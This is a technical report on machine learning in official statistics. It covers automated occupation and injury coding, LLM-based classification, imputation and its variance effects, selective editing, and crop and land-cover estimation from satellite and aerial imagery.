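The Bureau extended automatic coding from one of the six codes in 2014 to all six by 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives these percentages:

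| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 74 | 0 | 59 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 91 | 73 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
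| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

Neither the table nor the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, explains the sharp fall in 2020. The filing's history of the system gives the shares for 2019, 2021 and 2022 but omits 2020.

The pandemic is the most likely cause of the fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* gives an estimated 1,176,340 cases with days away from work at private employers in 2020, of which 390,020 were coded as "other" viral diseases. The Bureau's last published figure for that code was 20 cases, for 2015. The model therefore had almost no examples of a code that now covered a third of cases. If staff had coded all of these cases by hand and the model had coded the same share of the rest as in 2019, it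 would have coded about 60% of cases for occupation and 63% for nature of injury. The actual shares were 65% and 73%, so the virus could account for the whole fall. The fall for occupation is a little puzzling, because a nurse with COVID-19 has the same job title as any other nurse. Perhaps the Bureau sent whole cases to its staff rather than single codes.

A change of model may also have contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics replaced its neural network with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The Bureau dates this to the 2020 survey, while Oh dates it to 2021. A revised classification can be ruled out, because the Bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* lists a new occupation classification for 2019 and a new injury classification for 2023, but nothing for 2020.

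The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the fall in 2023 to the new injury classification, for which the model had fewer training cases. The detailed figures fit this explanation. The share for nature of injury fell from 95% to 72%, while the share for occupation, whose classification had not changed, rose from 83% to 89%. The overall share was back up to 84% during collection of the 2024 data.

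None of these percentages measures accuracy, and an office can raise the share of answers it codes automatically by lowering the threshold. The 2025 filing states that the transformer is more accurate but gives no figure to compare with the 2017 results.

### Industry and product coding, and models that move between surveys

Other offices code text automatically on a similar scale, though few of their results are as detailed. The Census Bureau's *Using an Autocoder to Code Industry & Occupation* describes a system in place by 2012 for the American Community Survey, which collects the industry and occupation of nearly 2.5 million people a year. Insee, the French statistical institute, uses a model in production to assign industry codes. Insee's *NACE Rév. 2.1 update* (2025) describes a plan to use a language model to help retrain it for a revised European classification.

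Industry coding may be easier than occupation coding, even when it involves more categories. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for a dozen or so coding tools. One tool reached 79% accuracy on a French industry classification with 732 categories, but 61% on an international occupation classification with 390. The two tests may have used different data, so this comparison is only rough.

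Product coding for price indices works in the same way, with some practical differences. A retailer's file might describe an item as "FZ PEAS 900G", which has almost no grammar, so fragments of words matter more than word order. Once an item has a code, the office can reuse it every month for the same barcode, and the model only has to code new items. A wrong code for a best-selling brand of coffee can distort an index more than a hundred wrong codes for items that hardly anyone buys, so an office should weight its test results by turnover.

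An office cannot assume that another organisation's model will work well on its own data. The tools that Langezaal and colleagues list were right 46% to 79% of the time on test cases from the same source as their training data. On data from other sources, three of them were right 17%, 20% and 26% of the time. Accuracy can drop because people in another survey describe their jobs at different lengths and in different words, and coders there may follow different rules for vague answers.

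Some ready-made tools leave difficult answers uncoded. *Feasibility and Reliability of Automated Coding of Occupation* tested one for a US survey of older people. The tool produced a code for 60% to 72% of the answers, compared with 95% to 100% for a professional coder. When it produced a detailed code, its agreement with the professional was just under 70% after allowing for chance.

### Large language models

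A large language model was trained on a great deal of text about jobs, so an office can use it to assign codes without further training on past answers. The simplest way is to give it a job title and ask for the code. However, the model generates the code as text and can produce one that does not exist, whereas a conventional classifier can only choose from its list. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) applied this method to millions of US job records and needed a second step to match invalid codes to real ones. Such a step does not catch codes that exist but are wrong.

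The alternative is to search the classification for likely codes first and let the language model choose among them. In *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (2025), the model receives a job title, a company name and a list of options, and is instructed to copy its choice exactly or answer that none applies. It may choose several codes if they fit equally well. A statistical office would need a rule for such ties, or could send them to a clerk.

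Langezaal and colleagues tested a system of this kind on 36,062 job descriptions from a health study. The system searches the coding index, which has definitions and a few example job titles for each occupation, and a language model picks a code from the results. The system matched the expert's four-digit code in 42.6% of cases, without any expert-coded training data. Human coders agreed with one another in 51% to 56% of cases, so even a perfect system could hardly have scored much higher against one expert's codes.

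Two conventional tools reached 46% and 61% with the same classification, on data similar to their training data. A language model with an index is therefore most attractive to an office that has no coded answers to train on, for example just after a classification changes. An office with a million coded answers can probably still do better by training on them. It can also use them to train an existing language model further, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did with an open-source model and its own injury cases.

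The accuracy an office needs depends on how it will use the codes. Langezaal and colleagues wanted occupation codes so they could estimate workers' exposure to harmful substances, and for that purpose their system was right 89.9% to 98.6% of the time. Many of the wrong codes evidently belonged to jobs with the same exposure as the correct ones, but they would still be errors in a table of employment by detailed occupation.

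Small models are cheaper to run because they need only some multiplication and addition for each answer, while a language model has to process the answer, the instructions and often a page of candidate codes. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* put several job records into each request to save time and computing. Either kind of model is likely to be cheaper than clerks, though. Langezaal and colleagues estimate that an experienced coder can code about 2,700 jobs a month, so their test data would have taken one person more than a year.

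An official series also needs a coding method that gives the same result when repeated, as a small model with fixed weights does. A language model may code the same answer differently on different runs, and if it is hosted online, its provider can change or withdraw it. An office can avoid changes and withdrawals by keeping a downloaded version and running it on its own computers. Clerks also sometimes code the same job differently from one day to another.

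Running the model in-house also helps with confidentiality. A job title, an employer's name and an account of an accident can easily identify someone, and an office with a legal duty of secrecy may not be able to send these details to an outside company. Removing the employer's name would protect the worker but also remove information that helps assign the occupation code. Even a model trained in-house can put confidentiality at risk if it has stored parts of its training data. Oh notes that the Bureau cannot yet share its model with outsiders, and that the model may have biases from the unfiltered internet text it was originally trained on.

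Language models could also help during the interview. If the two most likely codes for "firefighter/paramedic" have nearly equal probabilities, the software could ask whether the person mainly fights fires or treats patients. This would address ambiguity that later coding cannot remove, and would save staff a phone call. None of the three studies above tested this, since they all used descriptions that people had already written. An office that tried it would need to check whether the questions steer people towards particular answers and whether the new codes are still comparable with those of earlier years.

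### When clerks see the model's suggestion

An office can show clerks the model's best guesses for the answers below the threshold. Langezaal and colleagues cite a study in which suggestions cut experts' workload by 37.5% without making the results less valid. But clerks may accept a wrong suggestion they would not have thought of themselves, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Suppose that clerks working alone would code 70 out of 100 difficult answers correctly, and that the model's suggestion is right for 60. If the clerks accept all 60 correct suggestions and correct 15 of the 40 wrong ones, they get 75 answers right, which is better than working alone. If they correct only 5, they get 65 right and would have done better without the suggestions. The suggestions help only if clerks correct more than 10 of the 40 wrong ones.

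Kaplan designed an online experiment for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to test how a program's suggested codes affect people's choices. Participants were to code 24 fictional injury cases each, some with suggestions and some without. Some participants would read that the program was highly accurate and others that it could make mistakes. The suggestions would appear before or after the participant's own choice, and with probabilities, a ranking or neither. Some probabilities would be misleading, to test whether people followed them. Kaplan made no firm prediction because research had found both that people often settle for the first acceptable answer and that they distrust algorithms, even accurate ones. The Bureau had too few coders of its own for the experiment, so the participants were to be online workers, and the results would have been only a first indication of how trained staff behave.

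Language models may make anchoring worse, because they can produce a fluent reason for a wrong code. Langezaal and colleagues warn that such reasoning may mislead an expert into accepting the code. A clerk who sees only a list of three codes still has to think of the reasons for choosing one.

Anchoring also makes a model look more accurate than it is. If clerks tend to accept the model's suggestions and the office then tests the model against the clerks' codes, the test will count many of the model's mistakes as correct. The Bureau's experts coded their 1,000 cases without seeing any earlier code. An office that shows suggestions in daily work needs clerks to code a regular sample in the same way.

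## Editing data and imputing missing values

Even after coding, a data file has gaps and mistakes. Some people skip the income question, and some firms report turnover in euros when the form asks for thousands of euros. An office has to find the wrong values (editing) and fill the empty fields (imputation) before it adds anything up. Editing alone can use up to 20% of the resources for producing a statistic, according to Barragán and colleagues.

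### How a model fills a gap

Suppose that 1,000 people answer a survey but 300 of them leave out their income. The office knows everyone's age, occupation, working hours and region. Imputation with machine learning then takes four steps:

1. **Train.** The office fits a model to the 700 people who reported an income, using their other answers as inputs. It holds back some of the 700 for testing.
2. **Predict.** The model estimates an income for each of the other 300.
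3. **Check.** Software runs the completed records through the edit rules. A predicted wage for someone without a job breaks a rule, so the office might first predict whether the person works and only then the wage.
4. **Aggregate.** The office marks the imputed values and adds up the weighted records.

If ŷᵢ is the imputed value for person i, the total is

Ŷ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ (reported) + Σ wᵢ ŷᵢ (missing)

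Classic regression imputation follows the same steps, but the statistician has to decide in advance that, for example, age matters more for the pay of doctors than of cleaners. A random forest can find such patterns in the data.

Machine learning relies on the same assumption as the classic methods, that people who don't answer have similar values to respondents with the same known characteristics. Statisticians call values that meet this assumption "missing at random". Suppose that among managers in their forties, the 70% who answer earn €60,000 on average and the 30% who refuse earn €80,000. The true average is €66,000, but the model imputes about €60,000 for those who refused, so the estimate is 9% too low. Testing the model would not reveal the error, because the test cases are also people who answered. A more flexible algorithm would only predict respondents' incomes more precisely.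 To correct the error, the institute needs an input that explains the refusals, such as a tax record.

The assumption can fail in practice, as in a project by Germany's statistical office to estimate industrial turnover before all the reports are in. About half are still missing 15 days after the end of the month, and larger, more complex firms tend to report late. Barragán Andrés's report for the AIML4OS project, *Methodological aspects from use cases in Machine Learning techniques for early imputation*, explains that the early reports are therefore not representative, and that the model also needs each firm's reports from earlier months. It can then compare a large firm with its own past instead of with small firms. This does not help if firms are late because of something that happened this month, such as a merger.

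### Why the best prediction can be a bad imputation

UNECE lists five goals for imputation. The imputed values should be close to the true ones, be in the right order, have the right distribution, give the right averages and totals (with the right uncertainty), and be plausible. A method can produce values that are close to the true ones but poorly match their distribution.

Suppose that incomes have a variance of σ² and that the inputs explain half of it. As in classic regression imputation, the predictions leave out the unexplained scatter, so their variance is only 0.5σ². If 30% of incomes are missing, with the same chance for everyone, and the office fills in the predicted averages, the mean is still correct. But the variance of the completed file is

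0.7 × σ² + 0.3 × 0.5σ² = 0.85σ²

or 85% of its true value. This matters for any figure about the extremes. If incomes follow a bell curve with a mean of €30,000 and a standard deviation of €10,000, 6.7% of people earn less than €15,000. Among the imputed incomes only 1.7% are that low, so the office would publish 5.2% and miss more than a fifth of the people with low incomes. Income would also seem more closely related to the inputs than it is. Its correlation with the model's predictions would rise from 0.71 to 0.77.

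A better model loses less of the variance in income. If its inputs explained 90% of that variance, the completed file would keep 97% of it. Survey answers rarely predict income that well, though.

The same thing happens with categories. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of having finished upper secondary school and a 40% chance of having stopped before that. If the office assigns everyone the most likely level, it records all 100 as having finished. If it draws each person's level at random with these probabilities, it records about 60 as having finished. The random draw is less accurate for individuals, since it is right for only about 52 people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), compared with about 60 for the most likely level. An office that publishes tables should usually accept this loss of accuracy.

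For numbers, offices can add random noise, called a random residual, in regression imputation, which is the equivalent of the random draw. In the income example, the residuals have a variance of 0.5σ², which restores the full σ². Marco Di Zio recommends this in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Methodologies for Official Statistics* (2024), run by Istat, the Italian statistical institute. The office can draw the residuals from the model's errors for real respondents, but it should use respondents held back from training, because the errors for training cases are too small. Istat lists regression with random residuals as a next step in one of its trials, because it would preserve the variance better.

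Another remedy uses the model to choose a donor. If the model predicts €31,000 for someone, the office looks for a respondent whose predicted income is also about €31,000 and copies what that person reported, perhaps €26,500. This avoids negative wages, but the method cannot produce an income above the highest one reported, and where respondents are scarce it may use the same donor many times.

### What imputation does to the standard error

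Even when imputed values have the right distribution, software that treats them as observations understates the uncertainty of the office's estimates.

With 1,000 complete answers and a standard deviation of €10,000, the standard error of average income is 10,000/√1,000, or €316. If 300 answers are missing and the office fills in predicted averages, the usual formula gives €292. By this calculation, the survey became more precise because people refused to answer. In fact the inputs explain half of the variance and are known for all 1,000 people, while the other half is known for only 700. The true standard error is therefore about

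√(0.5σ²/1,000 + 0.5σ²/700) = €348

A 95% confidence interval would contain the true average only about 90% of the time. Adding random residuals does not solve this problem. It brings the calculated standard error back up to €316, but it also adds noise to the average, which raises the true standard error to about €369.

Multiple imputation deals with both problems. The office imputes the file several times, say 20, each time with new random residuals and with a model refitted to a random resample of the respondents. The refitting matters because the model itself would have been different with other respondents. The office then calculates the average income in each of the 20 files and combines the results:

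total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of files, W is the average of the variances calculated in the usual way, and B is the variance between the 20 averages. In the example W is 100,000 and B is about 21,400, so the total is about 122,500 and the standard error is €350. The published estimate is the mean of the 20 averages, which removes most of the extra noise.

Multiple imputation takes 20 times as much computing and still assumes that values are missing at random. It also leaves users with 20 files instead of one, which is awkward for a register that is supposed to have one value per person. The German turnover project used software designed for multiple imputation but set it to impute only once.

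### Italy's figures on education

Istat has tested machine learning on a much larger imputation problem, the education level of the whole population. Its census survey asks about 5% of residents, and the office estimates everyone else's level. Di Zio and Filipponi (2022) divide the population older than nine into three groups. About 22% have studied since 2011 and appear in the education ministry's records, which arrive late. About 73% have not studied since then but answered the 2011 census. The other 5%, mainly foreign adults, are in neither source.

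*An imputation procedure for the Italian attained level of education* (Di Zio, Filippini and Rocchetti, 2019) describes the official method, which uses log-linear models. Italy's statistical office cross-tabulates education with inputs such as age, citizenship and earlier education, and estimates the share of people at each level for every combination of inputs. With many inputs, some combinations contain very few people, so the model leaves out interactions that make little difference. The office then draws a level for each person from the estimated shares. Each of the three groups needs its own model, and staff have to choose and group the inputs by hand.

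Researchers at Istat compared this method with a neural network in *Multilayer perceptron models for the estimation of the attained level of education*. They used data on 312,813 people in Lombardy whose education level in 2018 was known from the survey. They excluded people with a complete school history because their level would have been too easy to predict. They tested both methods with five-fold cross-validation. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units, gave a probability for each of eight levels, and trained in about an hour. The imputed level was drawn at random, as in the official method.

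In one experiment the network used the same prepared inputs as the log-linear models. In another it used nearly raw data, with age in years instead of 14 classes, country of citizenship instead of just whether a person was Italian, and municipalities of birth and residence. One network replaced the three models and produced estimates about as accurate as the official ones, with less manual work. UNECE adds that the network was slightly better for individuals and the log-linear model better for small categories such as people with doctorates. In the workshop proceedings, Di Zio suggests that the inputs did not contain enough information for a better method to improve the results.

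The survey weights were a technical difficulty because most machine learning software is not designed to use them. If some kinds of people are more likely to be in the sample and the model does not account for this, its predictions for the population can be biased. Istat tried both weighting each person's prediction error by their survey weight during training and copying each record in proportion to its weight, then training on the enlarged file.

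A later comparison concerned the group with school records. De Fausti, Di Zio and colleagues, in *Applying Machine Learning to Longitudinal Administrative Data*, predicted the 2021 education level of about 480,000 people in Emilia-Romagna from records up to 2020, and checked the results when the ministry's data for 2021 arrived. They tested a random forest and two neural networks designed for sequences, a recurrent network and a variant with a longer memory (LSTM). Averaged over ten random draws, the results were:

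| | Random forest | Recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given their true level | 94.5% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Average error in the size of a category | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| The same without doctorates | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The LSTM was best for individuals, and the random forest was best for the table that Istat would publish. Doctorates are a partial exception, because the LSTM's total was also closer to the true figure of 225. The LSTM identified about 188 of the people who had a doctorate, and the random forest only 137. The random forest also gave doctorates to about 73 people who did not have one, so its total of 210 was not far off the LSTM's 218.

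The differences are small, and the test covered one region and one year in which most people's level did not change. It also left out the log-linear model, so it cannot show whether any of the three would improve on the official figures.

### Where simpler methods won

UNECE's trials of 2019 and 2020 included three other studies of imputation, with mixed results. VITO, a Belgian research organisation, tried to produce early estimates of energy statistics. It compared linear regression and two of its variants with a random forest, a neural network and an average of several models. No single machine learning method was best, or even better than a very simple one, although the average looked promising. The quarterly data ran from 2000 to early 2019, only 77 points in time, which gives a neural network little chance to find complicated patterns.

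Germany's statistical office tested imputation methods on its cost structure survey of manufacturing and mining firms. It deleted known values in several proportions and patterns, imputed them, and compared the results with the originals. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour method that gives closer neighbours more weight reproduced averages, spread and quantiles more reliably than the other methods. The random forest was also the fastest. The office thought it was too early to recommend either method for other surveys. Deleting values is a good way to compare methods, but because the researchers choose which values to delete, the test cannot show how well the methods work when firms have their own reasons for not answering.

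Statistics Poland imputed data on residents' trips and found that flexible models easily overfitted the training data. It warned against choosing a model by its prediction errors without checking the distribution and bias of the imputed values. It expected the imputed values to be accurate only on average for groups of similar people, not for individual trips.

UNECE generally advises comparing every model with a simple, accepted method. A linear model is hard to beat when the relationship is close to linear, because it has few parameters to estimate. Machine learning is more attractive when there are many inputs with unknown interactions and enough cases to find them.

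### Earlier figures from partial returns

In early imputation, the office predicts values for firms whose reports have not arrived yet, combines these with the reports it already has, and calculates the index in the usual way. Because it predicts a value for each missing firm, the office can also produce early figures for regions and industries that add up to the national total.

Germany normally publishes industrial turnover 45 days after the end of the month. In its trials of earlier estimates, linear regression performed better than random forests and other tree methods. A firm's turnover this month is closely and almost linearly related to its past turnover. A random forest also averages values from its training data, so it cannot predict a record high, whereas linear regression can. Estimating on day 20 instead of day 15 reduced the average error by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, depending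 on the method, because about 35% of reports were missing instead of 50%. According to Barragán Andrés, Germany has published the day-20 estimates as experimental data since January 2025. They are less accurate when unusually few firms have reported or a whole federal state is missing.

Spain publishes its index after about 51 days and tested estimates for day 20. Its model uses gradient boosting, which fits a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The traditional alternative gave each missing firm the average of the firms in its industry and size group. A third version of the estimate used only data from earlier months. The monthly results for 2021 give these errors in the national index:

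| Estimate for day 20 | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Model with this month's reports | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Model with earlier months only | 7.6% | 17.8% |

The group average and the model were each closer to the final index in six of the 12 months. For individual firms, the model's typical errors were two to five times smaller than the group average's. The group average's large errors for single firms must have mostly cancelled out in the total. In October, adding the current month's reports made the model slightly worse for individual firms but cut the error in the index from 5.3% to 0.8%.

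The model also flattened the seasonal pattern. It overstated the index in January and August, the two weakest months, and understated it in nine of the other ten. The group average was a rather weak benchmark because it ignored each firm's earlier reports. A stronger benchmark would have been the same firm's figure from a year earlier, adjusted for the growth of firms that had already reported. The German results suggest that this method might have done well.

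A project at Istat, Italy's national statistical institute, predicts which pupils will still be enrolled a year later. Among the younger pupils, about 1.2% belonged to the rare category, presumably those no longer enrolled. A logistic regression's estimate of the size of this category was off by 6.4%. A random forest's estimate was off by 4.6% with the same inputs and by 2.3% with the original, more detailed inputs. Neither model correctly identified more than about 26% of these pupils. Istat chose the forest's settings partly by their results on the test year, so the forest's advantage may be smaller in a new year. Istat does not consider the predictions good enough to use for individuals.

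Poland's project estimates the number of tourists in hotels and other lodgings. A random forest had much smaller errors than the other models, but it seems to have been tested on the same records it was trained on, which makes a flexible model look more accurate than it is. Even with this advantage, it predicted 53,474 tourists for March 2020, when the pandemic began, and the actual number was 40,046. Rounding the predictions to whole numbers, or capping them, made the totals worse. For example, if the model predicts 0.3 guests for each of 100 small guesthouses, the total is 30, but rounding each prediction reduces it to zero. An edit rule that makes each record look sensible can therefore make the published total less accurate.

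### Selective editing

Editing raises a different question, which is where an office should use its limited staff time. Correcting a small firm's turnover by €200 makes no visible difference to a national total. Selective editing gives each record a score and sends only the highest scores to a person. For an amount such as turnover, the score is

sᵢ = wᵢ × P(error) × expected size of the error, if there is one

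Suppose a large firm has a weight of 1, a 2% chance of an error and an expected error of €5 million. Multiplying these gives a score of 100,000. A small firm with a weight of 40, a 20% chance of an error and an expected error of €5,000 scores 40,000. Editors check the large firm first, although its report is probably correct.

An error in a categorical variable has no size, so the score is just the weight times the probability of an error, as in the Spanish health survey mentioned earlier. Barragán and colleagues estimate this probability with a random forest. They train it on past records that contain two versions of "social class", the value as first recorded and the value after clerks had checked it. The inputs are the variables the clerks look at, such as age, sex, education, industry and job situation. The model scores each new batch of questionnaires as it arrives. After clerks check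 the selected questionnaires, the office adds them to the training data and refits the model for the next batch.

To set the threshold, clerks first checked 5,000 sampled units in full. The half with the highest scores contained about 75% of the errors, a useful but modest improvement on the 50% that a random half would be expected to contain. However, the score is meant to find the errors that most affect the estimates, and this comparison counts all errors equally. Staff later completed the editing by examining the totals.

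Statistics Spain tested the version for amounts on 24,363 records of turnover in service industries. As staff worked down the list, it measured how far the total was from the fully edited total. Starting with the highest scores brought the total closer with fewer checks. This is a better test than counting errors because the total is the figure that gets published. Missing values need a separate model because they have no reported amount that could be wrong.

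### Learning from past edits

A model trained on edited data learns to find the values that clerks changed, which aren't always the ones that were wrong. Suppose an office has records for 1,000 self-employed people, 100 of them with a wrong income, and 1,000 pensioners, 50 of them with a wrong income. Clerks have always distrusted the self-employed, so they check all of those records and correct the 100 errors. They check only every tenth pensioner and correct five errors. Errors then appear 20 times as common among the self-employed in the training data, when they are actually twice as common. The model will send very few pensioners' records to the clerks, and a test against the same past edits won't reveal the problem, because it treats the 45 uncorrected errors as correct values.

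Clerks' mistaken corrections teach the model to flag correct values as errors. If clerks used to divide any unusually high turnover by 1,000, assuming the firm had not reported in thousands as instructed, the model learns to treat rapid growth as an error.

The UK's Office for National Statistics trained models in this way to find incomes that need correction in its survey of living costs and food. It used records from before and after manual editing, training the models on one quarter of 2018 and testing them on another. The models could predict which records clerks had changed, and a random forest did best. UNECE concludes from the trial that an office needs a carefully checked set of records for retraining and has to renew it regularly. It expects editing to become faster and more consistent but leaves open whether the office would save money, because it would still need some clerks as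 well as people to maintain the model. The models also predicted well only with long and complicated rules, so staff could not easily learn from them how clerks had edited in the past.

Selective editing can make such habits permanent. If clerks check only high-scoring records, only those join the training data, and the model never learns about errors in the rest. Spain avoided this at the start by using 5,000 fully checked units, but these become less useful as new batches arrive. An office can correct for this by having clerks also check a small random sample of low-scoring records in every round, without showing them the scores.

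If a statistical office filled in missing values in last year's file with group averages, a model trained on the whole file will partly learn to predict those averages. Offices mark imputed values, so they can leave these values out of the training data.

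## Statistics derived from images, websites and transaction data

Coding, editing and imputation all start from a survey or a register, so most of the values in the published total come from someone's answer or an official record. When an office measures crop area from satellite images, no such values exist. The published figure is then largely a sum of predictions:

Â = Σ aᵢ ŷᵢ

Here aᵢ is the area of field i, and ŷᵢ is 1 if the model predicts the crop in question and 0 otherwise.

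Statistics derived from images, websites and transaction data can be wrong because the model misreads the data or because the data leave out part of the population. Crop maps mostly have the first problem, since satellites pass over every field. An employment agency's records mostly have the second, since they show exactly what its customers earned before and after a job change but contain nothing about anyone else. Statistics derived from websites have both problems.

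### From radar images to hectares

Poland's statistical office estimates crop areas from images taken by the European Sentinel satellites. Łączyński, Slesiński and colleagues, in *Crop Monitoring with Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 Images in Poland*, describe the steps:

1. **Collect images.** Poland is often cloudy, so the office relies mostly on radar, which works through cloud. It uses about 1,050 radar images a year.
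2. **Outline the fields.** Software starts from the official map of farm parcels and splits those that contain several crops.
3. **Get labels.** Farmers declare their crops when they apply for EU subsidies. The office takes about two million parcels that are larger than a hectare and have a single declared crop, and samples 1,000 per crop in each strip that the satellite covers. It trains on 80% of them and tests on the rest.
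4. **Describe growth.** The radar signal changes as plants grow. For each pair of dates, the software calculates (T₁ − T₂)/(T₁ + T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the earlier and later signals. If the signal triples between April and June, the ratio is (1 − 3)/(1 + 3) = −0.5. Each field ends up with thousands of such measures.
5. **Train.** The office fits a random forest of 1,000 trees, drops the 5% of measures that matter least, and repeats this to find the best set.
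6. **Add up.** The model assigns a crop to every field, and the office sums the areas by municipality, district and province.

The model distinguishes 37 crops. Its overall accuracy was 70% in July 2025, and the office expected about 80% in October, when it would have images from the whole season. These are some of the July estimates:

| Crop | Area (hectares) | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Winter rapeseed | 969,207 | 0.97 |
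| Sugar beet | 254,732 | 0.94 |
| Rye | 623,639 | 0.87 |
| Maize | 1,883,463 | 0.81 |
| Lupin | 263,061 | 0.66 |
| Buckwheat | 171,746 | 0.60 |

The F-score combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of fields assigned to a crop that grow it. The formula is 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision). A low F-score does not measure the error in the estimated area. If sensitivity and precision for buckwheat are both 60%, the errors cancel and the estimated area is correct. If sensitivity is 90% and precision is 45%, the F-score is still 60%, but the estimated area is twice the true one.

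The 70% is also hard to translate into accuracy for the country's farmland. The sample leaves out small mixed fields, which are probably harder to classify than large fields with one crop. On the other hand, a test with equal numbers of fields per crop gives lupin as much weight as maize, although maize covers seven times the area.

Field experts check the model's estimate for each municipality against what they know and what local farmers tell them, and then set the final area. Most of these experts come from agricultural advisory services. The European Space Agency had expected the satellites to play a bigger role, and its *Next generation monitoring of agricultural activity in Poland* (2020) presented the system as the future basis of the country's agricultural statistics.

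The experts' check matters because areas counted directly from a map can be off by 15% or more, as de Simone warns in *Extraction of Crop Statistics from Crop Type Maps*. An office can correct the count with a random sample of fields, or it can base the estimate on a ground survey and use the map to make the estimate more precise. Zimbabwe used the second method, with a survey of more than 1,600 sample units. In Ukraine, the war made field visits impossible in many places and led to the suspension of farms' duty to report. FAO's *Crop Statistics using Weighted Area Estimators* describes how satellite estimates of sunflower area helped fill the gap, including in Russian-held regions that had published no farm statistics since the full-scale invasion began.

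### Using a model in another country

Few offices have the resources to build such a system alone, so AIML4OS, the European project behind the 2025 survey of offices, is testing whether existing models work elsewhere. From 25 models, it chose the Polish crop model and a French one that assigns each pixel of an aerial photograph to one of 15 types of land cover. By October 2025 the project's teams had run both for several countries or regions, according to AIML4OS's *Newsletter #6*.

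The French model's measured accuracy in Denmark's capital region depends on the reference data. De Fausti's *Very High-Resolution Land Cover Mapping* reports 99.6% at 993 points that people had classified from the photographs, but only 64.8% at 361 points from LUCAS 2022, the EU's field survey of land cover. De Fausti attributes the gap to differences between the two systems' class definitions, differences between what surveyors see on the ground and what a camera captures from a plane, and the photographs being two years newer. This is plausible, but it also limits what the 99.6% means. People classifying a photograph can see only what it shows, so their labels test whether the model reads the photograph correctly, not whether the photograph contains enough information for the statistic.

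Totals can agree better than single points do. For the Italian region of Veneto, the shares of land were:

| Land cover | Model, 2021 | LUCAS, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| Woodland | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| Grassland | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Built-up and other artificial | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Water | 7.1% | 3.3% |

De Fausti calls the agreement good, which is fair for most classes, but the model's estimate for water was more than twice the survey's.

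*Generalising Earth Observation AI-ML pipelines for European statistics* (Paulussen, 2026) reports that the crop model classified 97.5% of parcels correctly in a test, but it only had to distinguish winter crops, spring crops and winter rapeseed. The simplified radar data in the shared version could not support a detailed classification of about 300 crops. This is a serious limit because EU countries must report crop areas every year, and a category as broad as "winter crops" is of little use to users. The regulation that requires this reporting applies from reference year 2025, according to Eurostat's *EO-relevant ESTAT data collections about agriculture*.

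Paulussen concludes that neither model has been proven to transfer fully between countries. The crop team plans to use more detailed radar data and to compare its totals with harvest statistics. There are also practical obstacles: offices have few people who understand satellite data, they hesitate to put confidential records on an outside cloud service, and nobody has settled who would maintain a shared model.

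An earlier project shows how badly a transfer can go, even for an object that is plainly visible. De Jong, Bromuri and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Spatial Sustainable Development*, trained models to find solar panels in aerial photographs of Germany and the Netherlands. The best German classifier was 90% accurate on a test set in which half of the images had panels. The team then applied it to about 10,000 places in two German cities, where panels were as rare as they really are, and had experts check every image:

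| | Bonn | Düren |
|---|---|---|
| Images checked | 5,246 | 4,754 |
| Images with panels | 119 | 90 |
| Images the model flagged | 2,205 | 214 |
| Flagged correctly | 105 | 37 |

Counting the images in which the model detected solar panels would have given a total nearly 12 times too high. It would also have given Bonn ten times as many images with panels as Düren, although the true numbers were fairly close. Many of the false alarms were roof windows and other objects with a grid pattern, which are common in a dense city. When the team applied a Dutch model to German images, the share of flagged images that really had panels fell from 85% to 15%, partly because panels were rarer in the German images.

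The model was still useful for checking the state's register. Of the 142 images it flagged correctly, 35 showed panels missing from the register. Someone has to sort these from the false alarms, but that is less work than looking at every roof.

### What a picture shows and what an office infers from it

Mistakes in detecting solar panels are fairly easy to find, as in Bonn, because anyone can check whether a panel is on the roof. Mistakes are harder to find when the data do not show the concept being measured. UNECE describes a Dutch pilot that reached 74% accuracy on an open set of images and then moved on to labels for income poverty. Photographs do not show a household's income, so the model can only use things that tend to go with it, such as the size of houses and gardens. Attempts to tell from a firm's website whether the firm is innovative have the same problem.

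When a model predicts poverty from images of houses, an expert cannot correct the prediction by examining the image more closely, so the labels have to come from a survey or a register. The statistical office therefore still needs the source that it may have hoped to replace. The relationship between poverty and the appearance of houses can also change without any sign in the images. If the government raises benefits, poverty falls, but the houses look the same and the model predicts as much poverty as before.

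### Who is missing from the data

Even a model that makes no mistakes gives a wrong figure if the data leave out people or firms that differ from the rest. If c is the share of the population that the data cover, the error in an average or a percentage is

error = (1 − c) × (average of those covered − average of those missing)

If 80% of firms have a website, and 30% of those firms export compared with 10% of the rest, the true share of exporters is 26%, but an estimate based only on firms with websites is 30%. The error of 4 percentage points is the share of firms without a website (0.2) times the difference in export rates (20 points), so it is the same whether the office reads ten thousand sites or a million. If all the firms in a random sample of 500 answered, the estimate would have less than a 5% chance of being off by more than 4 points.

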